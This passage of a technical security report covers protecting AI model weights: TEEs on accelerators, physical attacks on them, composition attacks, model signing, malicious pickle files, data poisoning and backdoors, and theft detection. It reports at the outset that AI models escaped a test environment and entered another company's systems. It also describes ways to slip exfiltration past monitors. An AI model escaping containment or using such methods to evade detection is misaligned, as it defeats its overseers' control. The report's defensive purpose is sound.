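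A correct configuration is not enough either. Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists network protections across its research systems, confined execution and regular automated security tests among its remedies.

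An outbound limit would have done little in either case, because it protects against the theft of large files, and breaking into another company takes far less data than stealing 2 TB. For weight enclaves, having no cable is safer than having a firewall rule, because nobody can restore the connection by editing a settings file. Where a connection has to exist, the company can test it by running a harmless program inside the enclave that tries to reach an outside address and to send a dummy file faster than the cap allows. An alarm sounds if either attempt succeeds. The NIST control on which the draft bases its outbound limit already calls for such tests at regular intervals. They should also run after every change to the network, because a change can create an opening that earlier tests could not have found.

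## Protecting weights while chips are using them

Encryption and isolation still leave the weights exposed during use, because ordinary chips can only multiply numbers that are unencrypted. A payroll file might be readable for a few minutes a month, but the weights of a model in service are readable on every chip that holds them for as long as the server runs.

### Who can read a running model

An accelerator depends on a host computer, which loads the weights, sends the commands, and can normally read the accelerator's memory at any time. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) lists who could exploit this: the hypervisor (the software that divides a machine among customers), the host's operating system, another customer on the same machine, and anyone with physical access.

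*The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports a measured transfer rate of 57 GB per second from an unprotected Nvidia B300 accelerator to its host. At that speed, an attacker who controls the host can copy one chip's 182 GB share of the example model in just over three seconds.

The risk is greatest in partners' clouds, where another company runs the host. MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft for cloud customers, lists the system operator first among its attackers, meaning either a malicious insider at the cloud provider or an outsider who has gained the same privileges. The AI company is the operator in its own data center, but an attacker who takes over a host there can do the same things as a malicious cloud operator.

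None of the nineteen tactics in the current catalogue is specifically for protecting data in use. "Encrypt data" covers stored and moving data, as did its 2003 predecessor. The closest match is separating entities, but that tactic puts sensitive parts on different machines or networks. Protecting weights in use requires a barrier within a single machine that keeps out even that machine's administrator. Encryption can protect the weights on their way to the chip, but the verdict for protecting them while the chip is using them is "missing".

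The gap exists partly because the academic revisions of the catalogue appeared in 2012 and 2014, before Intel sold its first processors with a protected area for programs. Nvidia added such protection to its accelerators years later, with the Hopper generation. Architects now have to look elsewhere for guidance, for example in NIST's *Hardware-Enabled Security* (2026), a draft report on protecting data in cloud workloads.

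### How a chip earns the key

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected area meant to keep code and data hidden from the machine's own operator. Running work in such areas is called confidential computing. Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024), in *Ascend-CC*, designed a version for a Huawei accelerator in which the owner of the weights has to trust only the accelerator, and nothing in the host. For the example model, a design of this kind would work as follows:

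1. **Hardware root of trust.** At the factory, the manufacturer burns a secret key into the chip, where no software can extract it. The chip derives its other keys from this one, and the manufacturer's signature vouches for them.
2. **Measured boot.** When the chip starts, it checks the manufacturer's signature on its firmware and records the firmware's hash.
3. **Attestation.** The company's key service sends the chip a random number. The chip returns a signed report that contains this number, its identity and the firmware hash. An attacker can't reuse an old report, because the number would be wrong.
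4. **Key release.** The key service compares the report with its list of approved chips and firmware. If everything matches, it sets up a secure channel to the chip and sends the data key. The host forwards these messages but can't read them.
5. **Memory lock.** By now the host has copied the encrypted weights into the accelerator's memory. The chip cuts off the host's access to that memory.
6. **Decryption and use.** Only then does the chip decrypt the weights. It encrypts each answer before it lets the host fetch it.

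The chip must lock out the host before decrypting the weights. Otherwise, the host could copy them before the lock took effect. In Ascend-CC, the decryption program cannot start until the chip's memory manager confirms the lock, so a host that interrupts the process can stop the model from running but cannot get the weights. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires the same order, and also requires the chip to finish encrypting its output before restoring the host's access.

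The signature check in step 2 does not catch outdated firmware. A malicious operator can install an old version with a known vulnerability, and the manufacturer's signature on it will still be valid. The hash in the report reveals the old version if someone has removed it from the approved list. Whoever can edit that list can therefore release the weights, so changes to it should require two people.

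The chip also has to disable its debugging tools, because a tool that lets engineers read memory would let an attacker read it too. Nvidia's confidential mode switches off detailed profiling and restricts precise timers, which could leak information. Engineers then have to find performance problems without some of their usual tools.

Attestation proves which software is running, but not that the software is free of flaws. An approved serving program with a bug that lets a customer run code will still pass every check and receive the key.

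### What Nvidia's hardware provides

There are two ways to extend a TEE to an accelerator, according to a paper by Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs. Either the accelerator has its own protection, or a protected area on the host's processor connects to an accelerator that has none. In Nvidia's design, the serving software runs in a confidential virtual machine, which Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP shields from the rest of the host. The accelerator runs in its own confidential mode, and the two encrypt the data they exchange. The accelerator releases its session keys only after both it and the virtual machine pass attestation.

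Published accounts differ on whether weights are encrypted in the accelerator's memory. Asad and Grunseid say they are. Yin and Wang, citing an earlier study of the architecture, write that a firewall blocks access to the memory but that its contents are not encrypted. In their own tests, a long chain of matrix multiplications ran at full speed in confidential mode, which is consistent with unencrypted memory but doesn't prove it. The difference matters only against an attacker who can physically tap the memory, which is hard because the memory is in the same package as the processor.

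Outsiders have trouble settling such questions. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), an independent security study, notes that Nvidia publishes high-level overviews but leaves many technical details undefined, and that most of the relevant components are closed. The researchers had to intercept the traffic between components to learn how the system works. They reported their security findings to Nvidia.

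### How much speed it costs

Two sets of measurements from 2026 compare the same machines with confidential mode on and off:

| Work | Accelerators | Speed lost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication alone | One B300 | 0.2% | Yin and Wang |
| Serving, tuned software | One B200 | Under 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Serving a 229-billion-parameter model, tuned | Four B200s | 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
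| The same model, tuned | Eight B200s | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training | Eight B200s | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Serving at full load, standard settings | One B300 | 13–27% | Yin and Wang |
| Serving, standard software | B200 | 30–40% | Asad and Grunseid |

The accelerator computes as fast as before. When a single accelerator serves a model, nearly all the slowdown comes from the connection to the host, where every command and small transfer takes a fixed amount of extra time. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites an earlier study that found the same bottleneck in the previous generation. When several accelerators share a model, encrypting the traffic between them slows the work more than the host connection does. That traffic also accounts for all of the slowdown in training.

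Asad and Grunseid demonstrated the slowdown from the host connection with a small test program that sends the accelerator 181 commands for each step of text generation. In confidential mode, each command took about 12 microseconds longer, and a step took 2.4 times as long. When they recorded all the commands in advance and sent them as one bundle, the slowdown shrank to 4%.

Yin and Wang found that a standard setting that speeds up unprotected servers slows down protected ones. The setting is meant to overlap several transfers, but in confidential mode they have to wait for one another. Switching it off recovered 57% of the lost performance in one test.

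Loading time also depends heavily on the software. In confidential mode, a model of about 63 GB took 287 seconds to load with the standard program and 8.4 seconds with one that Yin and Wang wrote for the purpose. At those rates, one chip's share of the example model would take about 14 minutes to load with the standard program and 24 seconds with Yin and Wang's.

The company that runs 2,000 copies of the example model on eleven chips each has 22,000 accelerators. It needs about 680 more to make up for a 3% loss and about 7,300 more to make up for a 25% loss, so tuning the software is worth the effort for a service this large.

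The low figures warrant some caution. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, and Yin and Wang at Phala Network, so both teams have a commercial interest in confidential computing. Most of Yin and Wang's B300 results also come from single runs on a machine they had for a limited time.

Neither team measured traffic between servers, and the full version of the example model would not fit in the eight B200s that Asad and Grunseid tested. Eight B300s, with 288 GB each, could barely hold it, but Yin and Wang did not manage to test work across all eight. The results therefore do not show how much the full version would slow down. The 4-bit version would fit in two B300s, and a B300 system assigns protected chips in groups of one, two, four or eight.

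### Gaps that the SL5 draft identifies

Thiergart and colleagues name two gaps in current commercial accelerators. The first is that Blackwell's memory isolation and code verification depend on the host processor's TEE. An attacker who breaks into the confidential virtual machine can send the accelerator commands as its legitimate user. The draft requires the accelerator to control its own isolation, so that even a fully compromised host cannot override it. Ascend-CC shows that such a design can work on at least one chip.

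The second gap is that the manufacturers do not promise protection against physical attacks. The draft requires tamper protection for the compute cores and the accelerator's memory, where the weights are readable.

Yin and Wang describe a further gap in systems that allocate groups of B300 chips. A program on the host decides which chips are connected. Customers can check that their own connections work, but they cannot verify the program, its settings or the routes it has set up. An AI company using a partner's cloud therefore has to trust the operator to run and configure the program correctly.

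An AI company cannot close these gaps with software updates. Hardware security features take years to develop, so Thiergart and colleagues advise companies to negotiate with chip makers while a chip is still being designed. Their open questions include whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

### The physical attacks of 2025

In September and October 2025, researchers published three attacks on the TEEs of server processors. All three require physical access to the server.

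In Battering RAM, researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham broke Intel's SGX, which protects individual programs, and AMD's SEV, which protects whole virtual machines. They extracted sensitive data from both. According to KU Leuven, the equipment cost less than 50 euros. Maintenance staff or a government agency could carry out the attack without leaving a trace, and there is no easy fix because the weakness is in the hardware. The security firm Hacken reports that Intel and AMD acknowledged the research but said their threat models exclude attacks with physical access.

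WireTap broke the confidentiality of Intel's SGX with about $1,000 of equipment, according to The Hacker News (2025). SecurityWeek (2025) reported that Intel gave the same reply.

Both of these attacks worked on an older generation of Intel servers. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), by the WireTap team, extended the threat to current ones. The team compromised SGX and TDX on Intel servers and SEV-SNP on AMD's. They spent less than $1,000 on second-hand equipment that a hobbyist could use, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. Intel's security announcement, also titled *TEE.fail* (2025), treats this type of physical attack as out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Intel has also indicated that a processor update cannot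 fix the problem.

Intel and AMD consistently exclude sophisticated physical attacks from their threat models. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) pointed this out a few months before the attacks, and concluded that users have to trust the place where the machine stands. In 2025 the price of such an attack fell to a thousand dollars, which is the entire budget of an SL1 amateur on RAND's scale, although RAND's amateurs start without any access. Getting someone into the server room now costs more than the rest of the attack.

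The most serious result for model weights is that Chuang and colleagues extracted the attestation key from an Intel machine that still counted as fully up to date. With this key they could sign false reports for computers that had no protection. They also presented an Nvidia attestation from another computer as their own, and ran AI software without a TEE while passing Nvidia's checks. One of the systems they defeated was Phala Network's dstack, which Yin and Wang used to launch their protected test machines.

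An attacker with such a key could deceive the company's key service at step 4. The report would look correct, so the service would send the data key to the attacker's own computer. The attacker would not need to touch the accelerator's memory. If the key service accepts a valid report from any genuine Intel processor, tampering with one server could expose weights the company keeps in other buildings.

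Chuang and colleagues suggest either checking a machine's location or accepting only specific processors known to be in secure places. The second option suits an AI company well because it knows which machines it owns. With eight accelerators per server, the example service has 2,750 servers, and the list of their processors would fit in a small file. A key extracted from a second-hand processor would then be useless, and the attacker would have to reach a server on the list. The company should remove a server from the list before sending it out for repair or disposal. For servers in a partner's cloud, the company has to rely on the partner to say where each processor is and who can get to it.

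TEEs therefore protect weights well from attackers who break in over the network and from administrators who never enter the server room. If the attacker is a state that can recruit a technician, TEEs protect the weights only as well as the physical security around the servers does.

### Leaks built from approved operations

The SL5 draft's rule that only signed code may run in an enclave is not enough if an attacker can choose how to combine the signed programs. An accelerator runs many small programs, called kernels, each of which performs one operation, such as multiplying two matrices or copying a result to the host. The host controls the order in which kernels run and which parts of memory they use.

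An attacker who controls the host cannot alter the copying program, but can give it the location of the weights instead of the answer. If the chip blocks copying from that location, the attacker can first have it multiply the weights by an identity matrix, which leaves them unchanged, and then copy the product as if it were an answer. Every operation is on the approved list, but together they export the weights. This is called a composition attack. Encrypting the answers doesn't help if the attacker is also the customer who holds the key.

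Authorizing actors does not prevent attacks that combine approved operations, because it approves operations one at a time. Checking every possible sequence is also infeasible, because 20 approved programs and 181 commands per step allow more than 10^235 sequences. According to the SL5 draft, current commercial accelerators have no mechanism to prevent such attacks. The draft describes two possible remedies.

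The first is to attest the sequence of tasks, as Ascend-CC does. The model's owner computes a keyed checksum over the programs in their intended order. The host loads the encrypted model and puts the tasks in a queue. When the host gives the command to start, the chip locks it out of the model and the queue. The chip then checks that the queue contains the right programs in the right order, and stops if anything differs. A second keyed checksum, from the customer whose data the model will process, covers the programs' memory addresses, so the host can't redirect a task to a different program. The chip decrypts the weights only after both checks succeed.

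Dhar and colleagues built this on a Huawei Ascend 910A by changing its firmware. For language models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, the whole system generally added less than 0.1% to response time. The overhead was larger for a model with 125 million parameters, at 16% for very short inputs and 0.9% for inputs of about 2,000 tokens, because the checks took a fixed amount of time that was large compared with the computation.

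This prototype falls far short of what a frontier model would need. The chip had 32 GB of memory and handled one request at a time. The example model has 77 times as many parameters as the largest model tested, and its chips have to exchange intermediate results. The security analysis is informal and excludes side channels (leaks through things like timing or power use). A busy service also regroups its customers' requests from moment to moment, so its owner would probably have to approve many sequences instead of one.

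The second remedy is to merge many small programs into a few large ones, called fused kernels, and verify that these cannot leak data alone or in combination. If one program performs the whole calculation from prompt to answer, the attacker has no separate multiplication or copying step to misuse. Thiergart and colleagues point out that a company can do this without the chip maker's help, but that it may complicate the software.

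Fused kernels should also reduce the slowdown, since the host sends fewer commands. The host still assembles the bundles of recorded commands that Asad and Grunseid used from separate programs, so they are not a substitute for fused kernels. Fusing works only if the chip refuses to run any other code, and on Blackwell, enforcing that depends on the host processor's TEE. An attacker who defeats the TEE could bypass the fused kernels.

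Sequence attestation has a working prototype but needs the chip maker's cooperation. Fused kernels don't need that cooperation, but they still depend on the host. Thiergart and colleagues do not settle whether either is feasible for training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability research. Interpretability looks hardest because researchers constantly change their code, and each change would need a new approved sequence or a newly verified kernel.

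### Computing on encrypted weights

In principle, a company could run a model without ever decrypting its weights. With homomorphic encryption, a computer calculates directly on encrypted numbers, and only the owner of the key can read the result. In secure multiparty computation, several computers calculate the answer together, each holding a share of the weights that reveals nothing on its own. An attacker who stole the memory of one machine could not recover the weights from it.

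Dhar and colleagues rejected both methods as impractical because of their overhead. PUMA, a multiparty system from 2023, took about five minutes to produce one token with a model of 7 billion parameters. If the time grows in proportion to model size, the example model would need about 12 hours per token. Newer systems may be much faster, but even one a thousand times faster would take 43 seconds per token, or half a day for an answer of 1,000 tokens.

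## Verifying weights and code from training to release

Some attackers want to change the weights rather than read them, for example so that the model writes code with a weakness only they know about. Others change the code that handles the weights so that it sends the file out. Integrity means that nobody alters the weights, or the programs that handle them, without permission. The catalogue's tactic for this is verifying message integrity, which compares a file's hash with a trusted record of the correct hash.

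### From the training cluster to the inference server

Suppose the training run for the example model has just finished. The last checkpoint goes through six steps on its way into service:

1. **Hash.** The training job hashes each 1 GB piece of the file and every file that goes with it, such as the settings. It lists the hashes in a manifest. For the 2 TB of weights alone, the 2,000 hashes take up 64 kilobytes.
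2. **Signature.** The job signs the manifest with its private key.
3. **Record of origin.** The training platform signs a second statement, which names the training code, the datasets and any earlier checkpoint from which the run started.
4. **Approval.** Two custodians review the test results and sign the manifest's hash with their hardware keys.
5. **Transfer.** The weight store sends the pieces, the manifest and the signatures to the inference site.
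6. **Verification before loading.** The inference job checks the signatures and confirms that this version is still on the approved list, since an old version's signature stays valid. It then hashes the pieces it received and refuses to load the model if any hash differs from the manifest.

Converting a checkpoint, for example by removing the optimizer state or rounding the weights to 4 bits, produces a new file, so the sequence starts again. Each new file needs its own manifest and a record of the file it came from.

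*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing artifacts as early as possible and verifying them just before use. If the company signs only at release, an insider can alter the file between the end of training and the signature.

The OpenSSF Model Signing format (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, standardizes the first two steps. It stores the manifest and its signature in a separate file, so signing doesn't change the weights (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). Nvidia signs every model version in its catalogue this way.

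OMS works with a company's existing keys or with Sigstore, a service that issues the signer a short-lived certificate at login and records the signature in a log. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype on Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models, that automatically signed each model when its author uploaded it and recorded the signature in a public log. A frontier company would probably run a private log, because competitors could use public entries to see when it had finished a model.

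The encrypted pieces in the weight store already carry tags that reveal changes, but anyone with the data key can compute a valid tag, and every inference job gets that key. Signing the weights requires a private key that the jobs don't have. The signature has to stay trustworthy for as long as anyone uses the file, so signatures on weights should move to post-quantum algorithms sooner than signatures on connections.

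The signature has to cover more than the weights. A chat model comes with a template that wraps each user's message in the markers the model expects, and an attacker who edits the template can change what the model reads in every conversation. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through such files, which people often add or change after signing. Signing the whole package and checking the signature at inference time prevents the attack.

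Hashing 100 GB on a server's processor can take several minutes, according to *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025). At three minutes per 100 GB, the 2 TB file would take an hour, but 64 processor cores could hash its pieces in parallel in about a minute.

A compromised host is harder to defend against because it copies the weights to the accelerator after the check and can replace them with altered ones. Spoczynski and Melara, who work at Intel, propose hashing the weights on the accelerator itself. They say this takes less than a millisecond per gigabyte, which would mean reading over 1 TB per second, so the figure looks like a best case. Proving that nobody tampered with the check depends on an Intel feature that they treat as future hardware.

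The tactic of verifying message integrity also applies to model weights, with some changes. The company has to hash the weight file in pieces and, if an attacker may control the host, move the check into the accelerator.

### Files that run code when a program opens them

Some model files are programs. Python's pickle format, which the training software PyTorch has long used, stores an object as a list of instructions for rebuilding it. Loading the file runs the instructions, which can call almost any function, including one that passes commands to the operating system. An engineer who loads a downloaded pickle file in a job that can read the company's weights gives code written by a stranger the same access.

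In *PickleBall*, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) found pickle models in 44.9% of the popular repositories on Hugging Face. They also built two malicious models that got past two leading scanners, which look for forbidden functions. PyTorch's restricted loader permits only a short list of functions, but in 15% of the pickle-only repositories they sampled, it could not load at least one model. Some library developers therefore switch it off.

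One tool analyzes a library's source code to work out which functions its models need. In a test by its developers, the tool blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded about 80% of the 252 harmless ones.

Restricted loaders can have flaws too. *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files*, a GitLab advisory, describes a malicious checkpoint that corrupts memory in PyTorch's loader and may let an attacker run code. Rapid7 lists a 2026 vulnerability in SGLang, a model-serving program, in which the function for updating weights falls back to unrestricted pickle loading.

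A format such as safetensors, which holds only weights and a description of them, is safer, but the software that reads the description still needs checking. Unit 42, the research team at the security firm Palo Alto Networks, found that three libraries, published by Apple, Salesforce and Nvidia, could run code hidden in a model's settings. Two of the libraries worked only with safetensors files. The developers fixed the flaws, and Unit 42 had found no malicious use of them by December 2025.

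The tactic of validating input also applies to model files. An AI company can convert outside models to a data-only format on an isolated machine and allow only the converted files near its own weights.

### Signed code and the ban on interactive work

Under Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 draft, only tested and signed code may run in a weight enclave, a rule that amounts to an allow-list. Accelerators must also check signatures themselves, down to the small programs that perform single operations.

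The list protects better when it is more detailed. If it approves the Python interpreter as a whole, it also approves any script the interpreter runs. The NIST control behind the rule allows companies to list scripts, libraries and drivers separately, and an enclave needs that detail. Some training software also generates accelerator code while it runs. That code has no signature, so engineers have to generate and sign it in advance.

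Many researchers normally work in a notebook, where they type a few lines of code, run them on a loaded model, look at the result and change the lines. They may do this dozens of times a day. The draft's ban on interactive coding rules this out in an enclave. If testing and signing each change takes two hours, a researcher gets four attempts in an eight-hour day.

The rule also makes failures more expensive. An engineer would usually inspect a stuck training run with a debugger, but in an enclave the engineer has to rely on the logs that the signed program writes. If 20,000 accelerators cost $3 an hour each, waiting six hours for a tested fix costs $360,000. If the fault is in the newer code, the company can go back to the last working version in the meantime, provided it has kept that version signed and ready.

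Researchers can avoid some delays by debugging outside the enclave, on a small model with the same layout. They can also get one general analysis program signed and change only its settings. This works as long as the settings are simple. If they can contain any formula, the researcher can in effect write new code without getting it signed, and so can an attacker who takes over the researcher's account.

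Thiergart and colleagues do not estimate how much the rule would slow research or specify how thorough the testing must be. They ask for tests suited to the threat from states, but the guidance they cite mostly covers hardware, such as checks for counterfeit parts. Companies will probably use AI to review much of the code, and the draft warns that attackers may write code to mislead an AI reviewer.

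The closest match in the tactic catalogue is authorizing actors, because programs are actors too. This tactic needs a further change here because the company has to approve the exact contents of each program, not just a name or an account.

### Handing weights to partners and testers

The safest way to give outside testers access to a model is to leave the weights where they are. Testers can often do their work by querying the model. A tester who needs to fine-tune it or study its internals can send code for the company to check and run, though the tester then faces the same delays as the company's own researchers.

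A cloud partner that serves the model needs a copy. The company can prepare it as follows:

1. It converts the weights for the partner's chips itself and signs the result. If the partner did the conversion, the new file would not match any manifest the company had signed.
2. It encrypts the file under a data key that it uses for no other recipient.
3. It gives the partner the public key for checking signatures through a separate channel. An attacker who can replace both the file and the public key can make any file pass.
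4. Its key service releases the data key only to approved machines that pass attestation.
5. The contract states who may hold copies and when the partner must delete them. It also binds subcontractors, as the SL5 draft already requires for suppliers.

These steps let the partner detect an altered file, but a signature does nothing to stop the partner's staff from copying a genuine one.

The company and its customers may also want proof that the partner is running the right model. A proposal by Sharif to the Internet Engineering Task Force mentions providers that have substituted weaker models without telling customers. The proposal, which has not been adopted as a standard, would add a signature to every answer, with details of the model that produced it. The signature would be weak evidence if the partner could use the signing key freely, so the key would have to be inside a trusted execution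 environment that uses it only for answers from the approved model.

### Publishing open weights

Publishing the weights permanently ends their secrecy, so the approval step is the last chance to catch a mistake, such as a settings file that contains a password. Integrity still matters afterwards, because users need to know that their copy matches the one the developer released.

Many users instead run a smaller version of that file, made by somebody else and often with 4 bits per parameter. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a popular format for such versions. Of the 198 that could be assessed, none recorded everything needed to reproduce the converted file exactly. The missing part was always the build environment, meaning the compiler, processor type and settings used to build the conversion program.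 Small rounding differences between environments change the stored weights.

Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of the 4-bit files in four repositories from the published information alone. When they added one compiler setting and, for some models, the precision used for each part of the model, they exactly reproduced seven of the eight files they tested on ordinary server processors. They also found a setting that gave identical results on all the platforms they tried, with almost no loss of quality.

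A developer can therefore publish its own signed 4-bit version, or publish a complete recipe for the conversion so that anyone can check other people's versions. A signature from the person who made the conversion is less useful because it only identifies that person, who could have signed a file with a backdoor.

### Behavior planted before the first signature

A backdoor is a planted behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. If an attacker plants one during training, all six steps from hash to verification still succeed, because the file is exactly what the training job produced. The custodians' signatures prove who approved the file but not that the model is safe.

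Repeating a conversion doesn't help either if the original weights are malicious. An attacker can prepare weights that behave well at full precision and badly after rounding, so a correct conversion activates the backdoor. Sharif cites research in which this kind of attack succeeded 88.7% of the time and passed standard security checks.

Outsiders can tamper with training data more easily, since much of it comes from the public web. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in any of them, although the largest models trained on 20 times more clean data than the smallest. Assuming 1,000 tokens per document and the usual 20 training tokens per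 parameter, those documents made up about one in a million of the largest model's training tokens.

The study tested only simple backdoors with low-stakes effects, on models far smaller than a trillion parameters. More harmful or complicated behavior may require more poisoned documents. Even so, defenders can no longer rely on the common assumption that an attacker would have to poison a fixed share of an ever larger dataset.

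Filtering out so few documents is hard. If the example model trains on 20 trillion tokens in 20 billion documents, a filter might catch all 250 poisoned ones but also flag 0.1% of the harmless ones. Reviewers would then have to check 20 million documents, which would take one person about 170 working years at a minute each. The SL5 draft lets companies review a sample instead. A 1% sample would contain two or three of the poisoned documents, which a reviewer might well mistake for harmless.

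Real filters do much worse than this imaginary one. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and an AI judge on poisoned fine-tuning examples written to look like ordinary ones. Most configurations caught none. The best had an F1 score of 0.378, where a perfect filter, with no missed poison or false alarms, scores 1. *AI Integrity* (2026) cites Phantom Transfer, a technique whose poisoned datasets can evade even defenders who know the attack's exact goal.

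Thiergart and colleagues call reliable detection of poisoned data an open research problem. They require companies to record which version of the detector screened each item, including images, audio and code. When a better detector appears, the company can scan the old data again. If it finds poison, it can use the record of origin to identify every checkpoint that trained on that data and go back to the last one that did not. Without the record, it might have to distrust all its checkpoints.

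The tactic of validating input applies to training data only with changes. The most important change is a detector that works against a skilled attacker, and no such detector exists yet. The catalogue has no tactic for finding planted behavior in a finished model, so the verdict for that task is "missing".

### NIST's overlays for AI systems

NIST is preparing its own additions to SP 800-53 for AI, the *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. They got their present name in October 2026, after an executive order directed federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The overlays will adapt existing controls to particular uses and components, including training data, model weights and configuration settings. They are meant for a much wider range of organizations than the SL5 draft.

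NIST plans five overlays: one for using generative AI, one for predictive AI, two for AI agents and one for developers. The developer overlay is the most relevant to frontier weights. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay in January 2026. As of October 2026, the project's page listed no full public draft of any overlay.

Until the developers' overlay appears, companies have to write some of these requirements themselves. Version 0.1 of the SL5 draft requires signatures on code but does not specifically require them on weight files. A company can fill that gap by applying the draft's code-signing rule to weights, templates and settings as well.

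## Detecting theft, responding to it and recovering

Signature checks detect changes to a file, so they miss the copying of weights, which leaves the file unchanged. A company has to notice the theft from other signs, soon enough to act. The catalogue's detect, react and recover groups contain tactics for noticing an attack, limiting it while it is under way and repairing the damage.

### Known attacks and unusual behavior

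Misuse detection, one of two kinds of intrusion detection, compares network activity with records of known attacks, such as a common password-stealing program or a connection to a server that criminals have used before. It can catch an attack early, because a thief usually has to break into a laptop or steal credentials before getting near the weights, and those steps look much the same whatever the target. But too few weight thefts are known to reveal patterns specific to them, and a state may use methods that nobody has recorded.

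Anomaly detection flags departures from a baseline of normal behavior. This can reveal a new kind of attack, but if an attacker is already inside when the company records the baseline, the attacker's activity is recorded as normal. If the baseline updates itself, a thief can also increase outgoing traffic by 1% a day, doubling it in 70 days without any one day looking unusual.

Inference servers should suit anomaly detection because they do one job and send out answers in a consistent format. But Brown and colleagues point out that the servers' workload varies a lot, which could hide a theft.

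### Why bulk reads make a poor alarm

Someone copying 2 TB would stand out on an office network but is harder to notice in the example service, where 2,000 copies of the model each restart once a day and the weight store legitimately sends out 4,000 TB daily. One theft adds a single read, or 0.05%. If the number of restarts varies by 5% from day to day, the total changes by 100 reads.

Judging each read separately isn't a reliable way to detect theft because it produces too many false alarms. The service makes 730,000 reads a year, so an alarm that wrongly flags only one in a thousand goes off twice a day. If there is one theft in the year, staff have to find it among 730 false alarms, and they will probably have stopped looking closely by the time it happens.

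The check for data hidden in answers has the same problem. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues found at least one mismatch in 41% to 87% of harmless answers, depending on the model.

Other signals are rarer in normal operation:

| Signal | Why it stands out | How a thief could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| A connection to an unlisted address | Machines that hold weights need very few destinations | Send the data through a permitted connection |
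| A read by a new reader, or with no matching job start | The scheduler records every legitimate start | Take the weights from a job that has already loaded them |
| More data leaving the enclave than the answers account for | The logs show the length of every answer | Hide the data in the wording of the answers |
| Unexplained computation on a server | A thief may compress the weights before sending them | Compress a little at a time |
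| Someone opening a decoy file | Nobody has a legitimate reason to open it | Find out which files are real |

The second and third signals compare two records that should agree, so they work on both busy and quiet days. The service that sends 100,000 tokens a second produces about 35 GB of answers a day. If the company can detect a 1% surplus, a thief who stays below that needs four years to take the 0.5 TB version. At the large public service, which sends 1,000 GB a day, a thief staying below the same 1% needs 50 days.

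A decoy, or honeypot, might be a fake copy of the weights on a poorly protected server to which no employee has access. RAND includes decoys in its SL3 benchmark but adds that many experts believe they are ineffective. An insider who knows where the real file is doesn't need to open a fake one. Still, decoys are easy to make. Encrypted weights look like random data, so a file of random bytes with a convincing name is enough. The company has to exempt its backup software and file-search tools from the decoy's alarm, or they will set it off.

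At SL4, RAND goes further and requires every communication to match one of a small set of well-understood behaviors. Staff must investigate anything else and either add it to the set or treat it as a breach. This is realistic in a weight enclave that runs a short list of signed programs, but not on an ordinary research cluster, where people often do new things.

Intrusion detection carries over with changes, because large transfers, the usual warning sign, are routine here. The catalogue's other detection tactics need less adjustment. Detecting service denial still applies, and a flood of traffic is also a reason to check for theft, since it may be a distraction. Detecting message delivery anomalies applies too, although a passive tap on a fiber causes almost no delay.

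### How long a thief has to stay hidden

In 2025, Rinberg and colleagues divided thefts by speed. A fast theft is over before people can intervene. For example, an attacker who controls 10,000 servers could take a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. For the model they consider, that is 200 MB per server, which takes 1.6 seconds to send at 1 gigabit per second. An intermediate theft lasts days or weeks. Detection helps most with these thefts because staff have time to stop them. A slow theft lasts months or years, and the model may have lost its value by the end. Only automatic measures help against a fast theft. The most important is the outbound limit, which works even if nobody notices the theft.

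Brown and colleagues use a simple formula for the chance that a thief finishes unnoticed:

(1 − p)^T

where p is the chance of detection on any one day and T is the number of days the theft takes. They assume p is 0.1%. The table adds two higher values and applies all three to thefts of the example model:

| Theft | Duration | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 TB through the large public service | 12 hours | Nearly 100% | 99.5% | 97% |
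| 0.5 TB through the 100,000-token service | 14.5 days | 99% | 86% | 48% |
| 2 TB through a 1 Mbit/s cap | 185 days | 83% | 16% | Under 0.01% |
| 0.5 TB through a 63 kbit/s cap | 2 years | 48% | 0.07% | Almost zero |

Slowing the theft and improving detection therefore reinforce each other. A cap that delays the thief by six months helps little if the company almost never notices intruders, and good monitoring helps little if the theft takes only half a day.

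The formula overestimates the chance of detecting a long theft because it treats each day as an independent chance to catch it. A detector that misses a method on Monday will probably miss it on Tuesday too. Brown and colleagues also acknowledge that the formula ignores how an attacker becomes easier to detect when more active.

### Stopping a theft in progress

The main reaction tactic is revoking access. For a password-protected database, suspending the account usually ends the theft. For weights, the company may have to take several steps, each more disruptive than the last:

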